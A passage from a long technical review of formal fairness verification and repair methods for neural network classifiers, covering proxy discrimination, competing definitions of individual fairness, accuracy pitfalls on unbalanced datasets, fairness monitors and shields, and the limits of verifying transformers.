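Zhang and Sun ran Fairify on the starting networks but tested the trained ones only on people in the test data, and even a perfect score on such a test is weak evidence about everyone else. Huang and colleagues examined a network trained on the Adult dataset before and after other researchers had retrained it to reduce discrimination. The share of sampled people whose decision changed fell from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%, depending on the retraining method, but a solver still found a violation in every retrained version.

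Running a verifier on the trained networks would take little time. Kim and colleagues used FairQuant to check four ordinary networks that also had five hidden layers and 124 units. It took about four minutes for the Adult network, 19 seconds for Bank Marketing, just over a second for German Credit and a hundredth of a second for Compas. Zhang and Sun have published their code, so other researchers could retrain the networks and check them.

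A single counterexample in a network trained from weights certified as fair would disprove the closing proposition. Certifying the final weights would show that the network is fair even if the proof about training is wrong.

The verifier might also fail to decide even if the network is fair. If a lender ignores g and approves applicants with an income of 5 or more, any box that spans an income of 5 contains both refusals and approvals, so FairQuant cannot certify it. FairQuant stops splitting a box after about 20 cuts, when the box covers roughly a millionth of the input space. A fair network could therefore end up with no counterexamples but a small share of the input space undecided. PyFair had similar trouble with the networks that ignored age.

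A developer can settle some cases without a verifier by checking whether every weight on the sensitive attribute is exactly zero. Training with random replacement is unlikely to produce exact zeros, but the developer could set those weights to zero afterwards and measure accuracy again.

### Other ways to build in a guarantee

Zhang's later work has not closed the gap between the proof and the claim. *Optimisation Problems in Constrained Machine Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, repeats that the method formally guarantees fairness throughout training but reports no verifier results for the trained networks. Zhang plans further work on combining fairness with robustness. Other researchers do not seem to have published a reply.

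A sounder version of the argument might use a verifier that covers many sets of weights at once. Tumlin and colleagues include such a method in NNV3. If the method certified a network as fair for all weights within a given range, the network would stay fair through any series of updates that kept its weights in that range, and the argument would not need averages or straight-line approximations.

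So far, Tumlin and colleagues have demonstrated this only on recognising handwritten digits, not on fairness, and only for very small ranges. When the weights in one layer could vary by 0.2% of that layer's range, the method confirmed the classification of 69 out of 100 images. Training a network from almost zero changes its weights far more. They also say that the calculation slows substantially when the weights in wide layers or several layers vary.

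Another approach builds the guarantee into the network's structure. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a layer that enforces a chosen fairness constraint while the rest of the network trains as usual. The guarantee applies when the model is in use, so the network need not have been fair at every training step. The method covers only group fairness.

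## The case that the verified property is the wrong target

Verification, repair and fair training are only as useful as the property they target. Critics object that the strict form of individual fairness is too easy to meet, because a model can satisfy it and still disadvantage women. The relaxed form rules out almost every useful model if it has to hold for every possible applicant. Both forms depend on someone's judgement about which people are similar, and neither covers mistakes in the training data.

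### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Nobody needs a verifier to get a model that meets the strict form. Take any trained model f, pick one value c of the sensitive attribute, and feed c to the model for everyone. The new model is h(x, s) = f(x, c), so for every x and every pair of values s₁ and s₂,

h(x, s₁) = f(x, c) = h(x, s₂).

This proof covers every possible input and networks of any size. Deleting the attribute before training also works, because the model then has no input through which the attribute could affect a decision.

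Conversely, if a model meets the strict form for every input, then f(x, s) = f(x, c) for everyone, where c is any fixed value of the sensitive attribute s. A model without that attribute could therefore make all the same decisions, however the certified model was trained or repaired.

Deletion is an obvious baseline, but Ma and colleagues, Fayyazi and colleagues and Zhang and Sun all leave it out of their comparisons.

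ProF's main test used the strict form. On that test, deletion would have removed all the unfair cases from the full datasets and the random inputs, while ProF left a small share. Deletion would also have matched Zhang and Sun's perfect test scores, with no gaps in the proof.

The baseline would also have shown how much accuracy a network has to lose to be fair. ProF reduced accuracy by an average of 2.27 percentage points. With race as the sensitive attribute, Zhang and Sun's Compas network was 67.75% accurate, compared with 72.53% after ordinary training. A network trained without the race column might have lost less accuracy, or just as much. When Yurochkin and colleagues removed the sensitive directions from Adult, accuracy barely fell.

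Defenders of verification can answer that deletion is cruder than it looks, because removing an input after training means fixing it at some value, and the choice of value affects who gets a loan. In the lender's original rule, the cut-off is 5 if g is fixed at 0 and 3 if g is fixed at 1. A fixed value can also create combinations that were rare in the network's training data, such as a husband whose recorded sex is female.

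Zhang and Sun also point out that sensitive and permitted attributes are hard to disentangle because they are correlated in complex ways. Fayyazi and colleagues argue that changing the data or the outputs often fails to correct biases in a network's internal representations. These are good reasons to distrust deletion, but they apply equally to the strict form, since a network that infers a person's sex from other inputs can still get a certificate.

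The relaxed form of the property, which also allows permitted attributes to differ, is a better defence because deleting the protected attribute does not guarantee it. Deletion gave the weakest guarantees in the comparisons by Benussi and colleagues and by Wicker and colleagues, which used definitions of this kind.

### A certified model that uses a proxy

Suppose that g = 1 for men and g = 0 for women, and that equal numbers of each apply to the lender. The lender also knows whether each applicant has ever taken a career break; 90% of the men have not, compared with 30% of the women. Career breaks make no difference to whether people repay and are unrelated to income.

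The lender deletes g and trains a new model to reproduce its past decisions, which followed the rule income + 2g ≥ 5. That rule treated men and women differently only at incomes from 3 up to 5, where it approved men and refused women.

The new model has no access to g, but 75% of the applicants in this band without a career break are men, compared with 12.5% of those with one. The most accurate choice is therefore to approve the applicants without a break. If b is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, the new rule is

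income + 2b ≥ 5.

This is the old rule with b in place of g. It matches 96% of the old decisions, whereas a cut-off at an income of 5 matches only 90%, so training for accuracy favours the proxy. The table assumes that incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Lender's rule | Men approved | Women approved | Verifier's answer (strict form, all inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: income + 2g ≥ 5 | 70% | 50% | Counterexample |
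| Trained without g: income + 2b ≥ 5 | 68% | 56% | Certificate |
| Income only: approve from 5 | 50% | 50% | Certificate |

The verifier's answer is correct, because a man and a woman with the same income and career history always get the same decision. But women are 12 percentage points less likely to get a loan, for a reason unrelated to repayment.

*Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) gives education, zip code and preferred genre of music as examples of attributes that seem uncontroversial but can correlate with membership in a protected group. An individually fair algorithm can still treat groups differently based on such attributes.

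One reply is to add the proxy to the list of sensitive attributes. The verifier would then find that income + 2b ≥ 5 treats two people with an income of 4 differently. This works if somebody has identified the proxy, but in data like Adult, many attributes, such as occupation, marital status and working hours, carry some information about sex. Listing them all would leave the model little information to base its predictions on. It would also prevent the lender from using an attribute that predicts repayment, though the law on indirect discrimination may allow its use if the lender can justify it.

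Another reply is that the lender should keep g during training and remove its influence afterwards. A model trained on both g and b can match the old decisions perfectly by using g, so it doesn't need to give b any weight. If the lender then fixes g at 0, the model decides on income alone, with a cut-off of 5.

This is a good argument for repairing a trained model instead of deleting the attribute before training. But it depends on g absorbing all of the bias, which is less likely in a network with many correlated inputs. The strict form also certifies the proxy rule, so a verifier that checks the strict form cannot show whether the approach worked.

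### The relaxed form and chains of similar people

The lender example showed that the relaxed form can force a yes-or-no classifier to give everyone the same decision. The same chain argument works for any permitted attribute whose possible values lie close enough together.

Let v₀, v₁, …, vₙ be increasing values of one permitted attribute, with no gap larger than ε, and let z stand for all the other permitted attributes. Take two sensitive values, s and s′. The relaxed form requires

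f(z, v₀, s) = f(z, v₁, s′), because the values differ by at most ε

f(z, v₁, s′) = f(z, v₁, s), because the values are the same.

Together these give f(z, v₀, s) = f(z, v₁, s). The sensitive attribute has changed and then returned to s, while the permitted attribute has moved up one step. Repeating the argument n times gives f(z, v₀, s) = f(z, vₙ, s), so the model's output cannot depend on either the permitted attribute or the sensitive one.

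Ma and colleagues' test on Adult used a tolerance of one working hour a week. If the relaxed form had to hold for every possible person, 99 one-hour steps would link someone who works one hour a week to someone who works 100, so the model would have to predict the same income for both if they matched on everything else. It could still use education and occupation, because the test did not relax them.

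A tolerance of five years of age, an example that Biswas and Rajan give, would link a 20-year-old to a 70-year-old in ten steps.

If every permitted attribute is relaxed in this way, a chain that changes them one at a time can connect any two people, so the model must give everyone the same decision. This applies to any verifier that checks the relaxed form over all inputs, including Khedr and Shoukry's.

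The result depends on the gaps between possible values. With an ε of 0.01, the model must ignore working hours if they can take any value, but not if they are limited to whole numbers, as they probably were in FaVeR's tests. A certificate for the relaxed form is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which values the verifier allowed.

ProF avoids most of the problem because its guarantee is local. A chain can form only where the sets of people similar to two chosen people overlap. If two chosen people match on everything except that one works 39 hours a week and the other 41, an otherwise identical person who works 40 hours is similar to both, so all three must get the same decision. Such overlaps are unlikely among 100 people scattered across the Adult dataset, but they become more common as the developer protects more people.

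Biswas and Rajan also let a developer check only a chosen part of the input space, which they call targeted fairness. Their example is loan applicants in sales who have at least a high-school education and work more than 50 hours a week. Any chain then stops at the edge of the chosen region. The lender could get one certificate for incomes below 5 and another for incomes from 5 upwards, even though applicants with incomes of 4.8 and 5.1 would still get different decisions. Fairify's own division of the inputs into boxes does not exclude such pairs, because each box keeps the full range of a relaxed attribute.

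Fixed bands would break the chain too. If people count as similar only when their loans fall in the same band of 100, then people with loans of 1,001 and 1,099 are similar, but people with loans of 1,099 and 1,101 are not. A model can treat each band differently and still pass, but the edges of the bands are as arbitrary as a cut-off.

### How probabilities avoid the chain

The metric form avoids the chain because it compares people's chances of approval instead of their decisions. A common way to write it, which appears in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), includes a constant L:

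difference in outcomes ≤ L × distance between people.

Take the same distance as before, the gap in income divided by 10, and let L be 5. Two people whose incomes differ by 0.5 are at distance 0.05, so their chances of approval may differ by up to 25 percentage points. The lender could then use these chances:

| Income | Up to 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | From 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

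The chain from 4 to 6 still exists, but the chance of approval can now change slightly at each step. After four steps, it has risen from 0% to 100%. The lender can therefore refuse people with low incomes and approve people with high ones without treating similar people very differently.

The drawback is that chance decides some cases. Two applicants who both have an income of 5 will get different decisions half the time, and a refused applicant may not think a coin toss is fairer than a cut-off. A lender could avoid the randomness by publishing the scores, but using a cut-off to turn scores into decisions brings back the original problem.

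### Who decides which people are similar

The metric form also needs a distance between people, and whoever sets it largely determines what counts as fair. If any two people who are not identical are at distance 1 and L is 1, a model passes as long as it treats identical people identically. If everyone is at distance 0, a model passes only if it treats everyone the same. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) proves that this kind of manipulation is possible when a model predicts scores, and argues that individual fairness is a very weak requirement for some choices of attributes and distance.

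*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) objects that defining an agreed distance would itself require solving a difficult problem of fairness. Will Fleisher develops this objection in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021), arguing that deciding who is similar requires moral judgements, so individual fairness cannot define fairness. Treating similar people similarly is also not enough, since the lender that refuses everyone does that too. Fleisher also argues that no single distance can exist for many tasks, because the values relevant to the decision have no common scale.

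In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel point out that women are typically less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal histories. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men with the same criminal record reoffend. A risk score that ignores sex would assign all of them a 30% risk, which overstates the women's risk by half and could lead judges to treat them too harshly.

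Whether these men and women are similar depends on whether we compare their records or their risk. The strict form compares their records, so any model that meets it has to overstate the women's risk or understate the men's.

Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that individual and group fairness can rest on the same principles, and that the conflict arises from applying the measures without considering what caused the unfairness. If women's incomes are lower because of discrimination at work, for example, a distance could treat a woman with an income of 4 as similar to a man with an income of 5. A lower cut-off for women would then be compatible with individual fairness, though it would break the strict form.

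Binns also contrasts individual fairness with individual justice, the idea in legal philosophy that each case should be judged on its own merits. A distance is a general rule fixed in advance, so it cannot provide that kind of judgment.

Dwork and colleagues allow the distance to be imperfect and accept the "best" approximation that society has agreed on. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) replies that similarity between people is an "essentially contested construct", which means people can reasonably understand it in different ways depending on the context. Any practical measure is therefore likely to leave out something that matters.

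Several researchers have tried to learn the distance between people from human judgement. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) starts from the observation that people struggle to put a number on similarity but find it easier to say whether two people are similar for a given task. Even this is hard when the two people come from very different groups, so the method also uses comparisons within each group. It records the judgements as a graph that links people who deserve similar treatment, and can work with judgements on only some pairs.

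*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a qualified and fair-minded person who answers a limited number of questions. The method learns distances from a few representative people and extends them to people the arbiter has never considered. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes similar work in which a regulator recognises unfairness without having to define it. It also describes a study that learned a distance from people's judgements about defendants in the Compas data.

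These methods make a distance easier to obtain, but they do not settle whose judgement should count. Fleisher warns that a learned distance may reproduce the implicit biases of the people who supplied the judgements. Chains of similar pairs can also reappear. If A is similar to B and B to C, and each similar pair must get the same yes-or-no decision, then A and C must get the same decision even if the arbiter considers them very different.

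The best defence of verifiers is that a proof makes the assumption about fairness explicit. Any lender that uses a cut-off has already decided which differences between applicants matter, usually without writing it down. A certificate lists the sensitive attributes, tolerances or distances used, so a regulator or an applicant can read and challenge them. This is a good argument for stating the property precisely, but it gives no reason to think the stated property is the right one.

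### Labels that reflect past discrimination

A verifier examines the finished model, not the records used to train it. In the proxy example, the new rule disadvantages women because the lender trained it on discriminatory decisions, and the certificate would not show this.

Two of FairQuant's developers have since worked on this problem. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) ask whether changing a few training labels would have changed the decision about one person. They call the altered training data a counterfactual dataset. Someone predicted to have a low income could use one to show that the prediction depends on a handful of possibly biased records.

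Trying every altered dataset is impossible. With 10,000 training records, there are about 2.74 × 10³³ ways to choose ten labels to flip, and each would require training a new network. The method therefore ranks the records in two ways and flips the most promising labels first.

One ranking treats the network as if it were a linear regression, where the score for a person is a weighted sum of the training labels:

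score = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ.

Here yᵢ is the label of record i, and zᵢ measures how strongly that label affects this person's score. Suppose an applicant scores 0.52, the cut-off is 0.5, and one past customer's label has a weight of 0.03. Changing that label from 1 (repaid) to 0 (defaulted) lowers the score to 0.49, so the applicant no longer gets the loan.

The other ranking orders training records by their similarity to the applicant, measured by how many of the network's hidden units are on for both or off for both. The method combines the rankings, then flips one more label at a time and retrains the network after each flip. It stops when the decision changes or it reaches a limit on the number of flips.

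Kim and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets and found that changing a few labels was enough to change predictions. The method worked for people both near the decision boundary and far from it. It can also select people whose decision stays the same when their sensitive attribute changes, so it can raise doubts about decisions that a verifier of the strict form would classify as fair.

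A changed decision shows that the decision depended on those labels, but the labels may still be correct. An auditor would need a reason to suspect them, such as evidence that the lender used to refuse women who could have repaid. Because the rankings are heuristic, failing to find a counterfactual dataset does not prove that none exists. Some methods can prove that a prediction stays the same under any small change in the labels, but Kim and colleagues note that these methods cover simpler models, such as decision trees and linear regression.

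### Monitoring and correcting decisions in use

A global certificate of the strict form stays valid when the population changes, because the proof covers every possible applicant. This is an advantage over tests on old data. But the certified model's effects on groups can still change. If the share of women without a career break fell from 30% to 10%, the certified proxy rule would approve 52% of women instead of 56%, and the gap between men and women would grow from 12 to 16 percentage points. A local certificate may also cover few of the new applicants.

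Monitors address this by checking decisions as a system makes them. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that observes a bank's lending decisions and estimates the difference in approval rates between two groups. After each decision, it updates a range that contains the true difference with a stated probability. Each update takes less than a millisecond. The monitor does not need access to the bank's model, but it assumes that the process behind the decisions follows fixed probabilities.

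The stated probability can mislead someone who watches the monitor for years. If each estimate has a 95% chance of being right, some estimates will almost certainly be wrong over a long enough period. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also provide wider ranges that have a 95% chance of all being right, however long the monitor runs.

A monitor can measure what has happened so far, but predicting what comes next requires assumptions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this with a sequence of coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands tails on every toss until some unknown point, and heads on every toss after that. No finite record of tails can show whether the change is still to come. Similarly, a bank's record cannot rule out a change of policy tomorrow.

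Monitors like these only raise warnings. A shield overrides some of the model's decisions without changing the model. Older shields intervene only when the running average is about to leave its permitted range. Suppose a website shows adverts from companies A and B and must keep A's share between 40% and 60%. If A has had 40 of the first 100 places and the website picks B next, A's share would fall below 40%, so the shield gives the place to A.

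Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, replace this abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their shield overrides decisions at random, and the chance of an override grows as the average moves away from a chosen point. One of their formulas, with a target share of 50% and settings chosen here for illustration, gives

chance of an override = 1 − e^(−100(m − 0.5)²),

where m is A's share so far. The shield overrides only picks that would push the share further from the target.

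Suppose the website would pick A 70% of the time on its own. When A's share is 60%, the shield overrides 63% of those picks. At 55%, it overrides 22% of them, which leaves A with about 55% of new places. The share therefore settles near 55%, within the permitted range, and the shield changes about 15% of all decisions.

With suitable settings, such a shield provably keeps the share within the permitted range with high probability and brings it to a stricter target in the long run. If nobody tells the shield how often the website picks A, it can estimate that frequency. The guarantees weaken if the frequency changes, for example because someone retrains the model.

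The same approach can equalise approval rates between groups of loan applicants, but there it conflicts with individual fairness, because whether a shield overrides a decision depends partly on earlier applicants. Two women with the same income and career history could apply a week apart and get different decisions if the bank had approved too few women before the first application and enough before the second.

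## Do models that pass still tell applicants apart?

A lender that refuses everyone can get the same certificate as a lender with a sensible rule, so a certificate doesn't show whether a model can still tell good applicants from bad ones. Developers of repair and training methods usually respond by reporting accuracy, which tends to fall by only a few percentage points. A network that loses three points on the Adult dataset can still do much better than one that gives everyone the same answer, but on German Credit the same loss may wipe out its whole advantage.

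### What accuracy can and cannot show

For any model that chooses between a common answer and a rarer one,

accuracy = majority-class accuracy + share of people correctly given the rarer answer − share wrongly given it.

If a model beats the majority-class accuracy, it must give some people the rarer answer and be right about most of them. If it only equals that accuracy, the last two terms cancel. Both may be zero, or the model may be right and wrong equally often when it gives the rarer answer.

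Suppose a lender tests two models on 300 past borrowers, 210 of whom repaid.

| | Approves everyone | Refuses 60 people, half of whom defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 210 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Share approved | 100% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 60% |

We can tell these models apart by the share of applicants they approve and by their balanced accuracy, but not by accuracy alone. All three measures can be calculated from a confusion matrix, which counts the right and wrong answers for each outcome.

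The comparison also depends on who is in the test set. If researchers draw 300 people at random from the 1,000 in German Credit, the share of good risks will usually be between 66% and 74%. A network with 72% accuracy might therefore be no better than one that approves everyone.

### German Credit and Bank Marketing

Fayyazi and colleagues tested FaVeR on five German Credit networks with between 23 and 138 units. Four started with accuracies slightly above 69.33% and fell to that figure after repair. The fifth started at 69.33%, and the solver certified it without any repair. That accuracy would be 208 right answers out of 300. REGLO's repairs of the same five networks also averaged 69.33%.

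The most likely explanation is that all these networks classify every applicant as a good risk. Networks that made different decisions would be unlikely to get the same score so often. Fayyazi and colleagues note that networks tend to favour the majority class in unbalanced data such as German Credit, but they mention this only to explain why repair reduces accuracy more there.

Four of their five Bank Marketing networks ended at 86.88% accuracy. This is lower than the 89% majority share usually reported for the dataset, but REGLO's results suggest that it is the majority share in their test set. REGLO's average accuracy on these networks was 27.87%, which is the average of one network at 86.88% and four at 13.12%. Since 86.88 and 13.12 add to 100, these are the scores of a network that predicts "no" for every client and one that always predicts "yes".

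This is an inference from the scores, and some evidence complicates it. Before repair, one of the four networks, BM-5, already had an accuracy of 86.88%, and it gave the two people different answers in 18.33% of the sampled pairs of similar people. After repair, BM-4 and BM-5 each still gave different answers in 0.33% of pairs, so they gave almost everyone, but not everyone, the same answer. REGLO also repaired only 60% of the Bank Marketing networks, although a network that gave everyone the same answer would be fair.

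ProF's results on German Credit look similar. Ma and colleagues started with a network that got 218 of 300 answers right (72.67%). They repaired it once for sex and once for age, and each repaired network got 209 right. They found no unfair cases in the full dataset or among 100,000 random inputs, and four testing programs found none either. A network that approves everyone would also get 209 right and show no unfair cases.

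After CARE's repair for sex, the network had 69.33% accuracy, and its decisions still depended on sex for 2.46% of random inputs. It must still have made distinctions, because a constant network never treats two people differently. ProF's Bank Marketing network wasn't constant either, since it had 89.35% accuracy and still treated 0.29% of people in the dataset unfairly. That doesn't show how well it distinguishes between clients, however.

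With age as the sensitive attribute, Zhang and Sun report an accuracy on German Credit of 75.55% before training and 75.5% after, which would suggest that the network learned nothing. The 75.55% figure is doubtful, because each of the 200 people in the test set counts for half a percentage point, so no single test could produce it.

The starting accuracy they give for Bank Marketing, 71.0%, is also odd. A starting network that gave everyone the same answer would score about 89% or 11%. Ruoss and colleagues reported 71.0% as the majority-class accuracy for German Credit, and the starting figures for Adult, Compas, Health and Law School all match theirs to the last digit, so the 71.0% may belong to German Credit. If so, training raised accuracy on German Credit by 4.5 points, or nine more right answers out of 200.

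Even ordinary training produces networks that barely beat always giving the same answer on these two datasets. In Zhang and Sun's comparison, ordinary training reached 89.00% accuracy on Bank Marketing, while the four fairness methods ranged from 87.93% to 88.51%. We can't tell from these figures whether the fairness methods made the networks worse at predicting who will take out a deposit, because accuracy hardly measures that ability when so few clients do.

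### Adult and Compas

The results on Adult and Compas are much better evidence that a network can become fairer and stay useful. Before repair, ProF's networks beat a constant answer by about 10 percentage points on Adult and 20 on Compas, so they had a much larger advantage to lose.

ProF's average loss of 2.27 percentage points comes from nine repairs by Ma and colleagues. The table shows the six on Adult and Compas. The last column shows what share of the original network's accuracy advantage over a constant answer remained after repair. These shares are approximate because they assume majority-class accuracies of 75.4% for Adult and 54% for Compas, and the class balance in the test sets may differ slightly.

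| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ProF | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.24% | 82.50% | 72% |
| Adult, race | 85.24% | 82.05% | 68% |
| Adult, age | 85.24% | 83.67% | 84% |
| Compas, sex | 73.85% | 72.06% | 91% |
| Compas, race | 73.85% | 72.47% | 93% |
| Compas, age | 73.85% | 70.28% | 82% |

ProF therefore kept most of what these networks had learned, though the loss on Adult is larger than it looks from the raw percentages. In the Compas tests for sex and race, Ma and colleagues found no unfair cases after repair, as on German Credit. But accuracy on Compas stayed at about 72%, so a network can pass without giving everyone the same prediction.

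Some other methods lost more accuracy than ProF on the hardest of these tasks, Compas with age as the sensitive attribute. Accuracy fell to 65.43% with CARE and 63.24% with GRFT, which left GRFT with less than half of the original advantage. The simple method of training on flipped attributes was slightly more accurate than ProF, at 70.53%, and its average loss across all nine repairs was also smaller, at 1.81 points, but ProF did better on fairness.

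FaVeR's results on these datasets are mixed. All four of its Compas networks ended with accuracy between 71% and 73%, far above that of a constant answer. Nine of the 12 Adult networks ended between 78.7% and 84.0%. Three of these nine lost no accuracy, including AC-9, which stayed at 83.95% while its rate of disagreement on similar pairs fell from 13.33% to zero.

The other three Adult networks are less convincing:

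- **AC-12** fell from 77.70% to 75.55%, and its disagreement rate fell from 47.67% to zero. REGLO's repair of a different network, AC-2, also ended at 75.55%, so this is probably the majority share in the test set and AC-12 probably now gives everyone the same answer.
- **AC-4**, which the solver certified without repair, has an accuracy of 76.09%. It still disagreed on 1.67% of sampled pairs, so it isn't constant, but it does little better than a constant network.
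- **AC-5** ended at 71.92%. It distinguishes between people and is less accurate than a network that doesn't.

Ten of FaVeR's 26 certified networks have exactly the accuracy that always giving the same answer would probably get: the five German Credit networks, four from Bank Marketing, and AC-12. Another 13 are clearly more accurate. All 26 count as successes in the 100% repair rate.

As with AC-5, the reported accuracy of AC-4 and AC-7 differs between studies. Kim and colleagues measured 84.9% for AC-4, nearly nine points higher than in the FaVeR study, so FaVeR's poor result on AC-4 is weak evidence about the network they checked. For AC-7, Zhang and Sun quote 84.85% from the Fairify study, but Fayyazi and colleagues start from 81.03%.

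Zhang and Sun's networks clearly learned something on four of their six datasets. The table leaves out German Credit and Bank Marketing because their starting figures are unclear.

| Dataset | Before training | Ordinary training | Zhang and Sun's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.4% | 83.30% | 83.23% |
| Compas | 55.6% | 72.53% | 67.75% |
| Health | 68.0% | 80.70% | 80.70% |
| Law School | 73.7% | 84.41% | 84.40% |

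On Compas, the method achieved about 72% of the improvement that ordinary training achieved. On the other three datasets it lost almost nothing, so the perfect fairness scores on their test data can't come from giving everyone the same answer. On Adult, a much larger network with about 8.4 million parameters reached 84.93%.

However, a constant answer might explain the equally perfect fairness scores of an older method, by Wicker and colleagues. In the same comparison, it left every decision unchanged on Compas and Health, but its accuracy was only 55.37% and 68.93%. The method of Benussi and colleagues reached 55.95% accuracy on Compas. Changing the recorded race altered 4.29% of its decisions, so its answer wasn't constant, but it had learned very little that was useful. Both methods might have kept more accuracy with a less strict setting.

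The errors on Adult are also one-sided. Of the 6,512 test cases, Zhang and Sun examined 98 that other methods classified correctly and theirs got wrong. All 98 were people with high incomes whom the network predicted to have low ones. They suggest that the fairness constraint may make the network less likely to give a positive answer. This small shift towards the majority answer is hard to see in overall accuracy because other corrections offset most of the errors.

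### Certified networks with a known share of positive decisions

On unbalanced data, a classifier can look fair by giving nearly everyone the same label, so Khedr and Shoukry measured the share of positive decisions. The table compares some of their ordinary networks with ones trained using the global penalty.

| Dataset and form of fairness | Accuracy | Positive decisions | Partitions without a counterexample |
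|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, strict | 68.30% → 65.08% | 62% → 66% | 47% → 100% |
| Adult, relaxed | 84.55% → 82.34% | 21% → 17% | 6% → 100% |
| German Credit, relaxed | 75.30% → 73.00% | 79% → 72% | 9% → 95% |
| Law School, relaxed | 87.60% → 79.92% | 22% → 9% | 7% → 52% |

The Compas and Adult networks passed in every partition and still gave each answer to a substantial number of people. This is the clearest evidence that a network can pass a verifier over the whole input space without giving everyone the same answer. The Law School network's share of positive decisions fell by more than half, so it gained some of its fairness by moving towards a single answer. Almost half of its partitions still had violations.

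One of their German Credit networks shows that accuracy alone can wrongly suggest that a model approves everyone, so the FaVeR and ProF figures should be read with caution. They trained the network with the local penalty, under the strict form. Its accuracy was 69.66%, almost exactly the same as ProF's 69.67%, but it gave a positive answer to only 82% of people.

A network that gives everyone the same answer can also have an accuracy below 70%. The German Credit network that passed in every partition under the relaxed form was right for 199 of 300 people, or 66.33%. It could have rated everyone a good risk if the test set happened to contain 199 good risks.

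### How to check the repaired networks

Counting a network's decisions shows whether it is constant, meaning that it gives everyone the same decision. If a German Credit network approves all 300 people in the test set, its certificate is of no use to a lender that wants to identify bad risks. If it approves 280, the confusion matrix shows how many of the 20 it refused were bad risks. A fairer network that refuses the right people would have a balanced accuracy clearly above 50%.

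A test set can still miss unusual applicants whom the network treats differently. A solver could check for them by searching for any two inputs, similar or not, that get different decisions. If it proved that no such pair exists, that would show the network gives every input the same decision.

None of these checks needs a new method. FaVeR's disagreement rate and its second measure, how often people get the same answer as their nearest neighbours, can't replace them, because a network that gives everyone the same answer gets a perfect score on both. The repaired German Credit networks have perfect scores on both measures, but so does AC-9, which is far more accurate than a constant answer.

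Ma and colleagues have released ProF's code and scripts, and Biswas and Rajan have released their original networks and datasets. Other researchers could therefore repeat the German Credit repairs and compare the share of approvals before and after. Retraining Zhang and Sun's networks would allow the same comparison and help to explain the starting accuracies for German Credit and Bank Marketing.

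FaVeR is harder to check because Fayyazi and colleagues mention no public code in their paper. Someone could rebuild the method from the published algorithm, but it would be unclear which networks to start from because of the differences in accuracy for AC-4 and AC-7. Publishing the confusion matrix for each of the 26 repaired networks would avoid both problems.

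## Do the methods reach the language models now in use?

Fairness verifiers have checked networks that take a short table of attributes as input, the largest of which had about 10,000 units. A large language model has billions of weights and takes free text as input, such as a CV or cover letter. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, note that employers increasingly use such models in hiring. Proving that one of these models is fair is difficult because the model is so large and because the strict form of individual fairness is hard to state for text.

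### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best public evidence comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results from July 2026. The table shows the results of the winning program, α,β-CROWN, on five of the 30 sets of tasks. Like FairQuant, α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on a network's output and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose.

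| Task | Weights in the network | Inputs | Proved or refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photos (VGG16 network) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small images (residual networks) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small images (transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

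The VGG16 result shows that size alone does not rule out verifying a network. But the guarantees are local, because each of those 18 proofs covers only changes to one photo, sometimes to a single pixel.

The transformers, the same kind of network as language models, did worse, although they were almost 2,000 times smaller than VGG16. The task's designers had made them shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, but had also removed the images that a simple method could verify. Another program, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 images. However, the designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so the task can't show whether a program reports proofs too readily. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other tasks.

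Transformers are hard to bound because their attention layers, which control how much each word affects the others, multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 2. A verifier needs a simple upper bound on their product, and two are available:

qk ≤ 2q and qk ≤ 2k.

If q is 2 and k is 0, the product is 0, but the first bound allows 4. If q is 0 and k is 2, the second bound has the same problem. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two bounds and uses an optimiser to choose the best mixture for each product. On text classifiers with six layers, this method verified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

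Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage". Their largest models had six layers, and each proof covers slight changes to the numbers that represent one word. Those changes may be too small to turn one name into another.

Memory also limits verification. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026), verifiers usually have to fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one graphics card. At the precision verifiers use, a language model with seven billion weights would need 28 GB for the weights alone, while the competition's cards had 16 or 24 GB.

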